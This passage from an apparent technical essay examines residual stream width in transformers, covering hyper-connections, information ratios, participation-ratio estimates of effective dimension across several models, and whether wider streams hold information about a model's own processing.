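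Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residuals*, use a wide vector only between groups of layers. A learned matrix reduces it to d numbers, several ordinary layers process them, and a second matrix expands the result, which the model adds back to the wide vector. According to their fitted curves, an ordinary model needs 1.30 times as much computation to reach the same loss as a model with a wide vector of 2d numbers and four groups of layers.

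Only part of that gain comes from width, because the design also normalises the vector between groups. In a 12-layer test, the ordinary model had a validation loss of 3.194. Adding normalisation alone reduced it to 3.171, adding the matrices without widening the vector reduced it to 3.157, and doubling the width reduced it to 3.130. Widening therefore accounts for 0.027 of the 0.064 improvement. Tripling or quadrupling the width brought little gain beyond what the extra weights would explain.

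### What widening does to the ratios

If a stream is w times as wide and the layers stay the same, the ratios for the whole stream become

raw ratio = (L + 1) + Lm/(wd)
information ratio = n log₂|V| / (w · d · b)

For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B and four residual vectors per position, the raw ratio would be 33 + 28 = 61 instead of 145, and the information ratio would be 8.5 instead of 34. Adding more vectors could not bring the raw ratio below 33, because the stream still takes a new value after every layer. The information ratio would fall below 1 with 34 vectors.

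The number of bits in each vector matters too. The Qwen Team found that it could store the widened stream at 8 bits per number with almost no loss in quality. Four vectors at 8 bits have only twice the nominal capacity of one vector at 16 bits, so the information ratio in the Llama example would be 17.

### Why a block may still read only d numbers

These ratios describe the whole widened stream, but a block in a model with hyper-connections doesn't receive all of it. The block's weight matrices accept d numbers, so the model first combines the w vectors into one. In the earlier example, the block received 3 from the values 4 and 2, and would also have received 3 from 5 and 1. Giving it every vector separately would require input matrices w times as large. The information ratio for the Llama example is therefore still 34 if we count only what one block can read at once.

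Later blocks can combine the vectors with different weights, so a detail that one block misses may reach another. But the narrow connection still seems to waste some of the extra width. In *GHC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with 430 million parameters and found that increasing the number of vectors from four to eight in a simple version of hyper-connections lowered the loss by only 0.0028.

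They then divided each block's attention heads or neurons into eight groups and gave each group its own weighted sum of the vectors. Each group still reads d numbers, but the block can now read several different combinations. The total number of neurons and the compute for the main matrix multiplications stay the same. Going from four vectors to eight then lowered the loss by 0.0195, about seven times as much as without the grouping.

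The grouped version also allows negative weights, so grouping may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test with four vectors, allowing negative weights without grouping lowered the loss by 0.0034, and dividing the blocks into eight groups lowered it by a further 0.0162. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that narrow connections are the main reason existing designs gain so little from extra vectors.

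### How many directions models use

Nominal capacity grows with width, but a model may not make use of all the directions in a wider stream. A common estimate of how many it uses, its effective dimension, is the participation ratio. If λᵢ is the variance of a set of vectors along their ith principal component, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4. If one has a variance of 97 and the other three have a variance of 1 each, the value is 100² / 9,412, or about 1.06.

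In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) calculated participation ratios for eighteen models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. For each prompt, Guda took the residual vector at the last token and removed its component along the direction of the predicted token. Guda then split the rest into the directions in which prompts differed most, a second group in which they differed less, and a remainder spanning thousands of directions.

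The table gives results for four pairs of instruction-tuned models, averaged over five depths. The closed questions take an answer such as "yes" or a letter, and the open-ended prompts are the beginnings of short stories.

| Model | Width | Main directions, closed questions | Main directions, open-ended prompts | Remainder, closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 40.0 |
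| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 33.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 2.3 | 17.5 | 48.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 3.2 | 17.4 | 64.7 |

The effective dimension doesn't grow with width in any of these columns. Llama 70B has twice the width of Llama 8B but a slightly lower value for the remainder, and one of the two narrowest models has the highest value. Guda also writes that the remainder expands as models grow, but this refers to the number of directions available, which increases with width by definition.

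Changing the prompts has a much larger effect. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the average number of main directions rises from about 4 on closed questions to 13.6 on open-ended prompts. Guda concludes that the effective dimension depends on how many things the prompts require the model to distinguish.

Experiments on small models trained from scratch support this explanation. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by simple simulated agents that respond to one another. Each agent has a few hidden states, and a good predictor has to track how probable each state is. In the simplest case, with five agents and three states each, tracking the probability of every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while tracking each agent separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10, because the three probabilities for an agent add up to 1.

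The transformers learned to track each agent in a separate subspace of the residual stream, and the size of the representation grew linearly with the number of agents. Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the contents of one agent's subspace with values from a different sequence. In their main example, the predictions changed almost exactly as they would if the model were using those values. The number of dimensions therefore followed from the structure of the task, although real text has no comparably simple list of hidden states.

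### What the effective dimension can miss

The number of prompts limits how many directions such a measurement can detect. Guda used 224 closed-question prompts, 96 open-ended prompts and 84 varied prompts, so no model could have a participation ratio above 223 on the closed questions. Those 224 prompts are 14 questions with 16 phrasings each, so the question averages can span at most 13 directions.

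This limit probably doesn't explain why the results stay flat. For N independent, normally distributed samples, a true participation ratio of P gives a measured value of roughly

1 / (1/P + 1/N)

With 224 samples, a true value of 49 would appear as about 40, and a true value of 98 as about 68. If doubling Llama's width had also doubled the effective dimension of the remainder, the experiment should have detected the difference. The calculation is only approximate, because 16 phrasings of one question are not independent. The experiment could not have detected a doubling from 4,000 to 8,000, because those values would appear as 212 and 218.

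Faint signals are a more serious problem, because the participation ratio gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100, another 4,000 directions have a variance of 0.001 each, and every direction has noise with a variance of 0.0001. The participation ratio is about 1.08. If all the signals are normally distributed, the strong direction can carry about 10 bits and the faint ones together can carry about 6,900. Doubling the number of faint directions would double their total to 13,800 bits but raise the participation ratio only to 1.17.

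Small differences can also have large effects on what a model predicts. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the directions of the final residual vector that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. Across ten models, changing the vector along the weakest 5% of these directions moved the vocabulary scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. This happens because these directions help separate the leading candidates. If "cup" and "glass" are nearly tied, a slight change in the gap between them affects the probabilities more than a large change in the scores of thousands of implausible words.

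Xu ranked directions by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them, not by how much the vectors vary along them, so the result doesn't show that Guda's low-variance remainder contains much information. But Guda disturbed that remainder directly and found that text generation depended on it at every step. A low effective dimension therefore doesn't justify treating the other directions as empty.

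### Spare room or unused room

If the strongest variation takes up only a few dozen directions, a residual stream with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for a record of the model's own processing, and a wider stream has more. But it's possible that models leave this room unused because ordinary training doesn't reward such a record.

Kuratov and colleagues' storage experiments suggest that wider models have room for more state, since measured capacity grew slightly faster than width across their three Llama models. But those experiments used vectors produced by an optimiser, while the participation ratios describe vectors that models computed themselves.

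Models probably use at least some of the extra room. In the experiments with widened streams, widening lowered the loss even when the layers stayed the same size, and lowered it more when blocks could read more than one combination of vectors. The long-range vector in the Qwen model uses some of the extra room to keep an early result available to later layers. That result is far from a record of the full state, and training presumably favoured keeping it because it improved predictions.

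A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with residual streams of different widths and measure how well later layers could recover earlier activations, including those that don't affect the next token. If recovery improved with width, some of the added width would hold information about the model's own processing. If the loss fell but recovery stayed the same, the added width would serve only prediction.
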